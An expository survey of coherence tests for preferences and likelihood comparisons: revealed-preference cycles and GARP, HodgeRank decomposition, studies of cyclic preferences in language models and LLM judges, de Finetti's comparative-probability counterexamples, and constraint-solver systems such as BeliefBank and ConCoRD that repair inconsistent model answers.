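Samuelson asked in 1953 whether ruling out preference cycles up to some fixed length would guarantee a utility function. Wayne Shafer proved in 1977 that it would not for three goods, because the shortest cycle can be arbitrarily long. Peters and Wakker (1996), in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*, extended the result to every larger number of goods. With more than two goods, then, checking purchases in groups up to any fixed size cannot guarantee a utility function.

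Pair checks are still sufficient for some sets of prices. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, gives the exact condition, which applies after each price is divided by the shopper's budget. Among any three price lists, one must be at least as high as some weighted average of the other two for every good, or at least as low for every good. Suppose purchase 1 reveals a preference over bundle 2, purchase 2 over bundle 3, and purchase 3 over bundle 1, and that the first price list is no higher than an average of the other two. Bundle 3 is affordable at the second and third price lists, so it is also affordable at the first. Purchase 1 therefore reveals a preference over bundle 3, which contradicts purchase 3, and a pair check detects the contradiction. With two goods the condition always holds, which gives Rose's result.

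In Spanish data on 1,585 households, each observed eight times buying 15 kinds of goods, the condition also held for 69% of them. But Cherchye and colleagues also show that adding a single budget to a set for which pair checks are sufficient can create a cycle that runs through every purchase and contains no shorter cycle.

This limits what some tests of language models can show. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets almost exactly as a utility maximiser would. Each budget covered only two goods, so by Rose's theorem a longer cycle could appear only if two of the choices already conflicted. With more goods, longer cycles can appear without such a conflict, but cycles of all lengths eventually become rarer. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that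 violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A model that passes a test with very many goods may therefore have had little chance of failing it.

### Testing every length at once

Although no fixed list of small checks is enough, testing all the purchases together is easy. By Afriat's theorem, this only requires a test of GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, prove the theorem by way of a set of linear inequalities. Let $x_t$ be the bundle bought at prices $p_t$. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that

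$$u_s\le u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\quad\text{for all } s,t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of bundle $x_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is roughly the value of an extra unit of money at that purchase. If $x_s$ would have cost less than $x_t$, the last term is negative and $x_s$ must have lower utility. In the table, the bundle in each row must have strictly higher utility than the one in the next row. Going round all six rows would require the first bundle to have higher utility than itself, so the inequalities have no solution.

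A linear program can decide whether a solution exists. The inequalities number roughly the square of the number of purchases, while the possible cycles number far more. When a solution exists, it also supplies a utility function,

$$U(x)=\min_t\,[\,u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\,].$$

A program can also test GARP by drawing an arrow for every revealed preference, following the arrows from each purchase, and checking whether any purchase it reaches has a strict arrow back to the first. The computation grows with about the cube of the number of purchases, so a developer who limits the checks on revealed preferences to pairs or triples saves little computation and loses the guarantee of detecting any violation. Credences probably allow no comparable shortcut in general.

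### Separating a ranking from its loops

Real preferences are noisy, and calling them incoherent does not show how serious the inconsistency is or where it lies. HodgeRank, a method Jiang and colleagues introduced, uses the strength of each preference to measure the inconsistency and locate it.

Let $Y_{ij}$ be the strength with which the agent prefers option $i$ to option $j$, negative if it prefers $j$. If a single set of scores explains all the strengths, then $Y_{ij}=s_i-s_j$, and the strengths add up to zero round every loop. In general they do not, so HodgeRank chooses the scores that minimise

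$$\sum (s_i-s_j-Y_{ij})^2,$$

where the sum covers the pairs that the agent has compared. The differences between these scores are the ranking part of the data. Whatever remains circulates, in the sense that the preferences into and out of each option balance. HodgeRank splits this remainder into a triangle part, which is a combination of flows round triples of options, and a harmonic part, which adds up to zero round every triple and shows up only in longer loops. The three parts are at right angles to one another, so their sums of squares add up to the total for the data.

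Suppose each preference in the four-option square has strength 1. Around the loop, the strengths add up to 4, but differences between scores must add up to 0. The best-fitting scores are equal for all four options, so the ranking part is zero. The triangle part is also zero, because no three options have all been compared with one another. All of the data, with a sum of squares of $1+1+1+1=4$, is therefore harmonic.

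A mixed case is more typical. Suppose the agent prefers A to B by 5, B to C by 2, and C to D by 1, but prefers A to D by only 4. The ranking A, B, C, D fits the direction of every preference, but the three steps add up to 8, while the direct comparison gives 4. The strengths around the loop total $5+2+1-4=4$, so the harmonic part is 1 on each side of the square. Subtracting it leaves 4, 1, 0 and −5, which exactly match the differences between scores of 5, 1, 0 and 0 for A, B, C and D. The sum of squares for the data is 46, with 42 from the ranking part and 4 from the loop.

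If the agent in the square with equal strengths also compares A with C and is indifferent, the loops A, B, C and A, C, D each add up to 2, and the entire inconsistency moves from the harmonic part to the triangle part. The harmonic part would be zero whatever the agent answered, because the two triangles fill the square. The size of the harmonic part therefore depends on which pairs the agent compares as well as on its answers. When the agent has compared every pair, the harmonic part is always zero, so agreement on every triangle guarantees a single set of scores.

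Jiang and colleagues give a financial version of this result. If traders can exchange every good directly for every other, and no cycle of three trades makes a profit, then all the exchange rates follow from a single price list. If some pairs of goods can't be exchanged directly, a longer cycle may still make a profit.

The split also helps in judging how far to trust a ranking. A large triangle part with a small harmonic part suggests that the order of similar options is unreliable but the broad order is sound. For example, diners' combined preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, while nearly all of them rank truffles higher. Computing the split takes an ordinary least-squares fit, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is NP-hard.

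### Cycles in language-model preferences

The pairs that a study of language models compares determine whether it can find long cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated most questions ten times. They then measured how often a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. The rate was below 1% for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

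This test detects only cycles of three. Comparing every pair would have taken a lot of computation, so a program selected which pairs to compare. Suppose a model preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If the program skipped the pairs A and C, and B and D, no three of these options would all have been compared with each other, and the test would miss the cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices and found that the fit improved with scale. Strong, widespread cycles of any length would have made that fit poor, but a few would not. Even if every pair were compared, a low rate of cyclic triples would not rule out a very long cycle. If a model ranked all 500 outcomes perfectly except that it preferred the last to the first, all 500 would lie on one cycle, but only 498 of about 20.7 million triples would be cyclic.

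Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, questioned the finding of coherence with a different test. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, so that each outcome had a ladder of seven tiers. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. The models then compared every tier with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. If a model's values are coherent, it should choose a higher tier over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a lower tier over that statement.

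The win rates rose or stayed level across all seven tiers in only 59.5% of cases, averaged over 16 model configurations. This ranged from 10.1% for a base model, which had no training after its initial training on text, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. In an example on the website for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. It became less likely to choose the happiness at two of the six steps up the tiers.

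The 59.5% does not measure how often preferences are free of cycles, because a fall from 60% to 55% counts as a failure even though the model still prefers both tiers to the fixed statement. A cycle requires the win rate to fall from above 50% to below it, so that the lower tier beats the statement and the statement beats the higher tier. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict, and the closest never-falling curve fitted the win rates well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.93. They counter that models usually choose decisively, with win rates near 0% or 100%, which suggests that some reversals are complete cycles, but they do not report how many.

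Ajayi and colleagues also found mixed results on what improves coherence. Switching on reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, from 25% to 58% for the smallest, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 80% to 71%. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the middle-sized one scored highest. Scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for outcomes about life and species. They suggest this pattern may reflect real disagreement in the training text.

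The cycles in this design involve two tiers and one statement. Checking them is enough within a single ladder, because the model compares all the tiers with one another, so every longer loop has a shortcut between two tiers. It is not enough across ladders. If two ladders share the fixed statements X and Y, a model could prefer a tier of the first ladder to X, X to a tier of the second, that tier to Y, and Y to the original tier. This is the four-option square again, and the design doesn't compare the two tiers with each other or X with Y.

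Cycles have practical consequences when language models judge other models' answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested four selected triples of models on AlpacaEval's instructions, so they could find only cycles of three. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced intransitive preferences, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to what coin tosses would produce.

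Xu and colleagues then averaged the preferences over all the instructions and compared every pair among 20 models. They found no outright cycle, and because no pair was missing, this also rules out longer cycles in the averages. However, the strengths of preference were still inconsistent enough for the ranking to depend on the choice of baseline. Replacing the single baseline with a round-robin tournament raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. *ELSPR* (2025) addresses the problem earlier, by using graphs of each judge's comparisons to clean that judge's training data.

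*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) has the most complete design. For each of four tasks, seven open-weight models compared all 1,225 pairs among 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. Two of the tasks, on city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, had right answers. In the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Because the models compared every pair, checking triples is enough to show whether the majority preferences contain a cycle of any length. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

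Their statistical test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. The condition requires that if a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large to be explained by sampling noise around one ranking, even with the wording and order held fixed. This does not by itself refute the utility functions of Mazeika and colleagues, which let the noise differ between outcomes. If A's value is much noisier than B's or C's, a model can choose B over C almost always but A over C only 84% of the time, even though A has the highest average value.

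Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer comes from one of several coherent rankings. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will then choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, so its majority preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is coherent. Mixtures of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. But some models' answers about city populations also required several rankings, and those differences presumably reflect uncertain knowledge rather than competing values.

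A mixture of rankings cannot explain every cycle. Any single ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so a mixture can satisfy them at most two-thirds of the time on average. No mixture could therefore produce each of the three choices 80% of the time.

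## Likelihood comparisons that no fixed list of checks can certify

An agent may be able to say which of two events is more likely without being able to assign either one a probability. Its comparisons are coherent if a single probability distribution yields them all. Complete comparisons without ties have no cycles if no three options form one. But a ranking of events without cycles may still not fit any probability distribution, because events overlap and combine.

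### De Finetti's question

Suppose five candidates, numbered 1 to 5, compete for one post, and exactly one will get it. Each possible winner is a state, and an event is a set of states. For example, {1, 3} is the event that candidate 1 or candidate 3 wins. There are 32 events, including the impossible event, which contains no states, and the certain event, which contains all five. $A\succeq B$ means that the agent considers A at least as likely as B, and $A\succ B$ means that it considers A more likely.

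De Finetti's axioms for such comparisons are:

- The agent compares every pair of events, and if $A\succeq B$ and $B\succeq C$, then $A\succeq C$.
- Every event is at least as likely as the impossible event, and the certain event is more likely than the impossible one.
- If C has no state in common with A or B, then $A\succeq B$ exactly when $A\cup C\succeq B\cup C$.

By the third axiom, if candidate 1 is more likely to win than candidate 2, then "1 or 3" is more likely than "2 or 3". Comparisons that come from a probability distribution always satisfy the axioms. De Finetti asked whether, conversely, any set of comparisons that satisfies the axioms must come from some distribution. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, trace the question to 1931. According to Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain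 Probability Agreement*, de Finetti conjectured in 1949 that the answer was yes. He was replying to the mathematician George Pólya, who thought numbers should play little part in modelling belief.

The conjecture is true for up to four states. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five.

### Four comparisons that cancel out

With a suitable numbering of the states, their counterexample contains these four comparisons:

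$$\{4\}\prec\{1,3\},\quad \{2,3\}\prec\{1,4\},\quad \{1,5\}\prec\{3,4\},\quad \{1,3,4\}\prec\{2,5\}.$$

If a distribution gives the states probabilities $p_1$ to $p_5$, each comparison becomes an inequality, such as $p_4<p_1+p_3$. States 1, 3 and 4 appear twice on each side of the four comparisons, and states 2 and 5 appear once. Adding the inequalities therefore gives

$$2p_1+p_2+2p_3+2p_4+p_5\;<\;2p_1+p_2+2p_3+2p_4+p_5,$$

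which is impossible. Any three of the comparisons can hold together, as the weights below show. Dividing each weight by the total of its row turns the weights into probabilities.

| Weights of states 1 to 5 | {4} and {1,3} | {2,3} and {1,4} | {1,5} and {3,4} | {1,3,4} and {2,5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 2 < 4 | 3 < 4 | 3 < 4 | 6 > 2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1 < 3 | 2 < 3 | 6 > 2 | 4 < 5 |
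| 1, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1 < 3 | 6 > 2 | 2 < 3 | 4 < 5 |
| 1, 4, 1, 5, 4 | 5 > 2 | 5 < 6 | 5 < 6 | 7 < 8 |

To refute the conjecture, the four comparisons must also belong to a complete ranking that satisfies the axioms. A method of Conder and Slinko produces one, starting from weights that make all four comparisons ties, such as 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. These weights rank the 32 events with nine ties. Four are the comparisons above, and each of the other five adds the same states to both sides of one of them. For example, adding state 2 to {4} and {1, 3} gives the tie between {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. The method then breaks every tie in the direction of the comparison it comes from.

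The resulting ranking orders all 496 pairs of events without ties or cycles. It satisfies the third axiom because adding the same states to two events doesn't change the difference between their weights, and the tie-breaking follows the same rule. But no probability distribution fits the ranking.

Snow describes how this kind of fault affects bets. Suppose the agent chooses between two one-dollar tickets four times, always taking the ticket on the event it thinks more likely. It should then expect the four tickets it chose to pay more in total than the four it rejected. But both sets pay $2 if candidate 1, 3 or 4 wins and $1 if candidate 2 or 5 wins. Snow calls this less dramatic than a Dutch book, since the agent loses nothing. However, the agent would lose money to a money pump if it started with the four rejected tickets and paid a small fee for each swap.

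### The cancellation conditions

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg repaired the axioms by ruling out every contradiction of this kind. The logician Dana Scott gave the repair its usual form in 1964. Let $\mathbb{1}_A$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which states belong to A. For each number $m$, the cancellation condition is:

$$\text{if }\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}_{A_i}=\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}_{B_i}\text{ and }A_i\succeq B_i\text{ for all } i<m,\text{ then }B_m\succeq A_m.$$

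The first part requires every state to appear equally often among the A's and the B's. The probabilities of the A's then add up to the same total as those of the B's, so if the A is at least as likely as the B in each of the first $m-1$ comparisons, it cannot be more likely in the last. The same comparison may appear more than once in the list.

Complete comparisons that satisfy de Finetti's second axiom are coherent exactly when they meet this condition for every $m$. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) sketches the proof, which resembles the geometric half of the Dutch book theorem. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities. If the inequalities have no solution, a standard theorem guarantees that they add up to a contradiction when weighted by suitable whole-number multipliers. Repeating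 each comparison as many times as its multiplier gives two lists in which every state appears equally often, and these lists violate the cancellation condition for some $m$.

A similar cancellation condition for ordinary options is much weaker because whole options must match on the two sides. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) proves that this condition requires only that every option is at least as good as itself and that preferences are transitive. Matching states instead of whole events allows many more cancellations. The four comparisons above involve eight different events, so they would not cancel if whole events had to match.

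The contradiction can also be written as a cycle, but only if the ranking covers more than events. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) extends the ranking to lists of whole numbers, in which a state can count more than once, and shows that the original ranking is coherent exactly when the extended one has no cycles. In the example, the agent's four tickets correspond to the list (2, 1, 2, 2, 1). By the agent's ranking, each swap improves the list, but after four swaps the list is back to (2, 1, 2, 2, 1).

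### How many comparisons to check

The number of comparisons that must be checked together grows with the number of states. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn considered rankings that have no ties and satisfy de Finetti's axioms. For $n$ states, he defined $f(n)$ as the smallest number such that any of these rankings is coherent if it has no contradiction among $f(n)$ or fewer different comparisons. The axioms already rule out contradictions among two or three comparisons, so extra checks start at four.

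The work of Kraft and colleagues implies that $f(n)$ is at most $n+1$. Each comparison corresponds to a list of $n$ numbers, one per state. If positive multiples of some of these lists add up to zero, so do positive multiples of at most $n+1$ of them. Fishburn proved in 1997 that $f(n)$ is at least $n-1$ for six or more states, and conjectured that it is exactly $n-1$ for five or more. Conder and Slinko confirmed this for six states but refuted it for seven. They started from the weights 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, and broke the ties to produce a ranking with a contradiction among seven comparisons but none among six or fewer.

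| Number of states | Different comparisons to check together |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | De Finetti's axioms are enough |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 8 to 13 | $n$ or $n+1$ |
| 14 or more | $n-1$, $n$ or $n+1$ |

Slinko (2007) reports in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* that Conder obtained the results for eight to thirteen states. Marshall shows in *On the Existence of Extremal Cones and Comparative Probability Orderings* that Fishburn's conjecture also fails for 1,725 of the 1,842 prime numbers of states between 132 and 16,000. Conder and Slinko conjecture that $f(n)$ equals $n$ for seven or more states.

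These numbers count distinct comparisons, but a contradiction may require using the same one several times. Conder and Slinko give another ranking of seven states whose smallest contradiction uses seven comparisons, one of them twice. Much less is known about the total including repeats. Kraft and colleagues remarked without proof that a total of $n!$ is enough for $n$ states, or 5,040 for seven states.

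Short checks still find most incoherent rankings in small cases. Conder and Slinko listed every ranking without ties that satisfies de Finetti's axioms for five and six states, with the states numbered in order of likelihood. For five states, 30 of the 546 rankings (about 5%) are incoherent, and all 30 contain a contradiction among four comparisons. For six states, 45,257 of 169,444 (about 27%) are incoherent, and all but 270 contain a contradiction among four comparisons. These counts give every ranking equal weight, so they don't measure how often a real agent would have an incoherent one.

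Incoherence can also be more severe with six states than with five. For every incoherent ranking of five states, some probability distribution turns a few strict comparisons into ties but reverses none. The weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 give one such distribution. With six states, 5,202 incoherent rankings have no such distribution.

### Why a finite list of axioms fails

Longer contradictions would not matter if some finite list of axioms ruled them all out. *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (Scott and Suppes, 1958) gives an early result against such lists, but for a different kind of comparison. There, an agent compares differences, for instance by judging whether two sounds differ in loudness by more than two others do. The judgements are representable if numbers can be assigned to the sounds so that the differences between the numbers match the judgements.

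Scott and Suppes proved that no finite list of universal axioms picks out exactly the representable finite sets of such judgements. A universal axiom has the form "for all x, y and z, such-and-such holds" and never requires some further object to exist. Checking it therefore requires looking at only a fixed number of objects at a time. A finite list would work only if, for some number $n$, any set of judgements were representable whenever every part of it with at most $n$ objects was.

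Scott and Suppes showed that no such number exists by constructing ever larger counterexamples. The smallest has ten sounds in order of loudness. The four steps between neighbouring sounds from the first to the fifth equal the four steps from the sixth to the tenth, in a different order. The total difference from the first to the fifth should then equal that from the sixth to the tenth, but the agent judges it to be smaller. The remaining judgements can be chosen so that leaving out any one sound makes the rest representable. Scott and Suppes left open whether a finite list could work if its axioms could also require objects to exist.

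Ibeling and colleagues proved that no finite list of axioms that apply to all events, added to the basic rules of logic and ordering, captures every valid principle about which events are more likely. For every $m \geq 6$, Fishburn had constructed an incoherent ranking of the events on $m$ states whose smallest contradiction involves $m-1$ comparisons, and their proof uses these rankings. Merging the states into at most $m-3$ groups, and keeping only the events made of whole groups, leaves a coherent ranking.

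This limits any scheme that enforces a fixed list of relation types on likelihood comparisons. Ten events divide the states into at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ groups. With 1,027 states, there is therefore an incoherent ranking that is coherent on any ten events and all the events built from them with "and", "or" and "not". This ranking would satisfy every relation type that involves at most ten events, even if a developer applied each one to every possible choice of events. A longer list would detect this ranking but miss others with more states.

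A fixed list of checks can certify numerical credences as coherent if the agent gives a credence for every event. The credences are coherent if none is negative, the certain event gets 1, and $c(A\text{ or }B)=c(A)+c(B)$ whenever A and B cannot both happen. Each of these rules involves at most three credences. The ten candidates at 1/9 each pass checks on small groups only because the model has not been asked for its credence in combinations such as "candidate 1 or candidate 2". For likelihood comparisons, no fixed list of checks is enough, even if the agent has compared every pair of events. Ibeling and colleagues show that a finite list is enough if the agent can also compare sums of probabilities.

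Another repair is to add events. Suppose the five-candidate agent also considers two fair coin tosses and regards their four results as equally likely whoever wins the appointment. The agent can then pair each of the four contradictory comparisons with a different result of the tosses, and combine the four less likely events into one large event and the four more likely events into another. De Finetti's axioms imply that the second large event is more likely, because each of its parts is more likely than the matching part of the first. They also imply that the two are equally likely, because each candidate appears with the same number of toss results in both. Checking the axioms therefore reveals the contradiction, but there are now 20 states and more than a million events. Snow doubts that de Finetti would have welcomed this repair, since he wanted to base probability on personal judgements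 without relying on coins or other gambling devices.

### Testing a given set of comparisons

A linear program can test any finite set of comparisons without a list of axioms. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states and a margin $t$. The program maximises $t$ subject to

$$\sum_{i\in A}p_i-\sum_{i\in B}p_i\ge t\quad\text{for every comparison }A\succ B,$$

with $p_i\ge 0$ and $\sum_i p_i=1$. For a comparison that allows a tie, 0 replaces $t$. If at least one comparison is strict, the set is coherent exactly when the program finds a margin above zero. For the first three comparisons in the example, the weights 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1 give a margin of 1/8. Adding all four constraints gives $0\ge 4t$, so the margin cannot be positive. When the test fails, the multipliers in the program's dual solution identify a set of comparisons that contradict one another.

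The agent need not have compared every pair. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies such partial sets of comparisons, in which some are strict and others allow ties. Conder and Slinko used linear programming to test all their rankings. Listing the rankings for six states took 12 hours, and testing them took only a little longer.

As with credences, checking coherence is hard because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of independent claims. Ibeling and colleagues recount a proof that deciding whether a set of comparisons is coherent is NP-complete when the events are logical formulas. If $m$ comparisons are coherent, some distribution that gives positive probability to at most $m$ states satisfies them. A proof of coherence can therefore be short even when there are a million states, but it is hard to find which states to use.

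## Repairing a whole set of answers with a constraint solver

A program can check all the answers together instead of in small groups. It stores them, lists the known relations between them, and looks for the set of changes that resolves the conflicts with the lowest total penalty. Two systems from 2021 and 2022 did this for simple factual questions.

### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built their system around Macaw, a question-answering model. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements they gave it about animals and plants, but it also accepted many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom, so only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

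The system leaves Macaw unchanged and stores each answer in a memory, along with Macaw's confidence in it. Kassner and colleagues also prepared weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", drawing on public databases of general knowledge. A solver then treats the answers and rules as a weighted MaxSAT problem, marking every statement true or false so that the total weight of the violated conditions is as small as possible. Macaw's answers count as conditions too, so the solver changes an answer only if doing so avoids violations with a greater total weight.

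For example, Macaw accepted that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence in these answers is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and that rejecting an answer adds its confidence to the penalty while breaking a rule adds 1. Keeping all three answers breaks the rule that no plant is a vertebrate, for a penalty of 1. Rejecting only "a pine is a plant" breaks the rule that trees are plants, for a penalty of 1.9. Rejecting "a pine is a tree" as well breaks no rule, but the penalty is still 1.8. Rejecting only "a pine is a vertebrate" also breaks no rule and has the smallest penalty, 0.7, so the solver rejects that answer.

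The table shows the results after Macaw had answered every question.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With reminders | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| With both | 86.6% | 97.0% |

F1 combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. Consistency is the share of rules that the answers satisfy, counting only rules whose "if" part the system accepts. The reminders repeat earlier answers before a related question, for example "a swallow is not a fish" before "does a swallow have gills?"

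Consistency improved accuracy here because most of Macaw's errors were false claims that conflicted with several true ones. The solver can also introduce errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules in favour of "cat" outweighed a strong rule against it.

The test used 2,612 rules and 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Each rule applies to one animal or plant at a time, so the task splits into 85 separate problems with about 150 statements each.

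### ConCoRD

BeliefBank depends on rules that people have prepared. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, used a second model to detect the relations instead. Their system, ConCoRD, works in four steps:

1. A question-answering model gives one or more candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
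2. Another model rewrites each question and answer as a statement.
3. A natural language inference model, which judges how two sentences are related, decides for each pair of statements whether one implies the other, they contradict each other, or neither.
4. A MaxSAT solver chooses one answer to each question. If the question is yes-or-no, it can reverse the original answer.

Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the solver chooses that answer and 0 otherwise. Let $q_r$ be the detector's confidence in relation $r$. In its basic form, the solver maximises

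$$\beta\sum_i z_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;-\;(1-\beta)\sum_{r\text{ broken}}\log\frac{1}{1-q_r}.$$

The first sum rewards answers to which the model assigns high probability, and the second penalises broken relations. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight the model's probabilities get relative to the detected relations.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose most likely answer for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 60% and Kabul 40% for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 90% and Atlanta 10% for Georgia. The detector is 95% confident that the two Tbilisi answers contradict each other. If both sums count equally, keeping Tbilisi twice scores $0.41+2.20-3.00=-0.39$. Changing the second answer to Atlanta scores $0.41-2.20=-1.79$, and changing the first to Kabul scores $-0.41+2.20=1.79$, so the solver chooses Kabul.

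On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1% to 91.4%, and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. With the prepared rules instead of the detected relations, F1 was lower (86.2%) but consistency was slightly higher (93.4%). Macaw's starting scores differ between the two papers, so their gains are not directly comparable. ConCoRD also raised the accuracy of an image-question model from 65.6% to 70.6% on 6,751 questions about 725 images. For the larger Macaw model, the solver corrected 723 answers but made 277 correct answers wrong.

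### Contradictions among three statements

ConCoRD's solver handles all the detected relations at once, so it can resolve a conflict that runs through a long chain of pairs. But it cannot use a relation that the detector does not report. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example with three statements: a train arrives at either 8 or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. No two contradict each other, and none implies another. A detector that judges pairs would therefore report no relations, and the solver would keep all three statements even though they cannot all be true.

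The opening example in Mitchell and colleagues' paper has the same form. Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Removing any one of these answers resolves the conflict. A detector given only two of the answers must supply the third itself to find the conflict. This is easy for facts about sparrows but harder for unfamiliar ones.

BeliefBank covers some relations among more than two statements. Kassner and colleagues reversed their rules to produce conditions such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or …", which include every animal on their list that has a tail. The solver can therefore detect a conflict when the system answers that X has a tail but is none of these animals. This works only because the list of animals is fixed in advance.

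Song and colleagues trained a network to judge whole sets instead. It is a version of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which reads all the statements in random order and returns a single number, called the energy. During training it sees a consistent set $C$ and an inconsistent set $I$, with the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\;E(C)-E(I)+\alpha\bigr).$$

The penalty disappears once the inconsistent set's energy is higher by at least the margin $\alpha$. Song and colleagues also joined sets to teach the network degrees of inconsistency. For example, two inconsistent sets joined together should have a higher energy than one. The network then classifies a set as inconsistent if its energy exceeds a threshold.

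They tested the network on two collections of sets, with an average of about 3.5 statements per set. In Set-LConVQA, which consists of questions and answers about objects, every inconsistent set contains two answers that directly conflict. In Set-SNLI, some conflicts appear only when three or more sentences are taken together. They also tested combinations of up to four sets. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for recognising consistent and inconsistent sets.

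| Judge | What it reads | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Pairs | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o | Whole sets | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | Pairs | 0.908 | 0.655 |
| o3-mini | Whole sets | 0.974 | 0.919 |
| Energy network | Pairs | 0.697 | 0.563 |
| Energy network | Whole sets | 0.987 | 0.981 |

The two OpenAI models reasoned step by step after seeing a few examples. The energy networks were trained and tested on the same collection.

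Missed conflicts among three or more statements explain only part of the gap between pairwise and whole-set judges. On Set-LConVQA, a perfect pairwise judge would make no mistakes, yet all three pairwise judges did worse than their whole-set versions, probably because of false alarms. Four sets joined together have about 14 statements, or 91 pairs. A judge that wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of consistent pairs would reject about 60% of consistent sets of this size, since $1-0.99^{91}\approx0.60$. The trained pairwise judges did best when Song and colleagues ignored conflicts in up to roughly 20–40% of a set's pairs, which fits this explanation.

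GPT-4o also raised false alarms when it read whole sets. It recognised 74% of single consistent sets from Set-SNLI as consistent, but only 29% of sets made by joining four of them. The energy network recognised 96% of the joined sets.

The network learned less general logic than these scores suggest. After training on one collection, it scored only 0.432 or 0.508 on the other, where calling every set inconsistent would score 0.416. In another test, Song and colleagues collected GPT-4o's separate answers to related questions about cause and effect. The network detected 54.8% of the inconsistent sets, while GPT-4o detected 39.2% when judging its own answers. The network can therefore help flag inconsistent sets, but a low energy does not prove that a set is consistent.

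### Why testing coherence is hard

All these systems treat each statement as true or false, which suits facts about animals better than forecasts. Suppose ten candidates each have a one-in-ten chance of getting a post, and exactly one of them must get it. These credences are coherent, but any MaxSAT solution that satisfies the one-winner rule treats one candidate as certain to win. Testing credences for coherence requires finding a probability distribution over possible worlds that matches them, instead of a single world.

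No efficient method can do this for every set of statements unless P equals NP, because the task is linked to 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three claims or their negations with "or", as in "x or y or not z". The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true.

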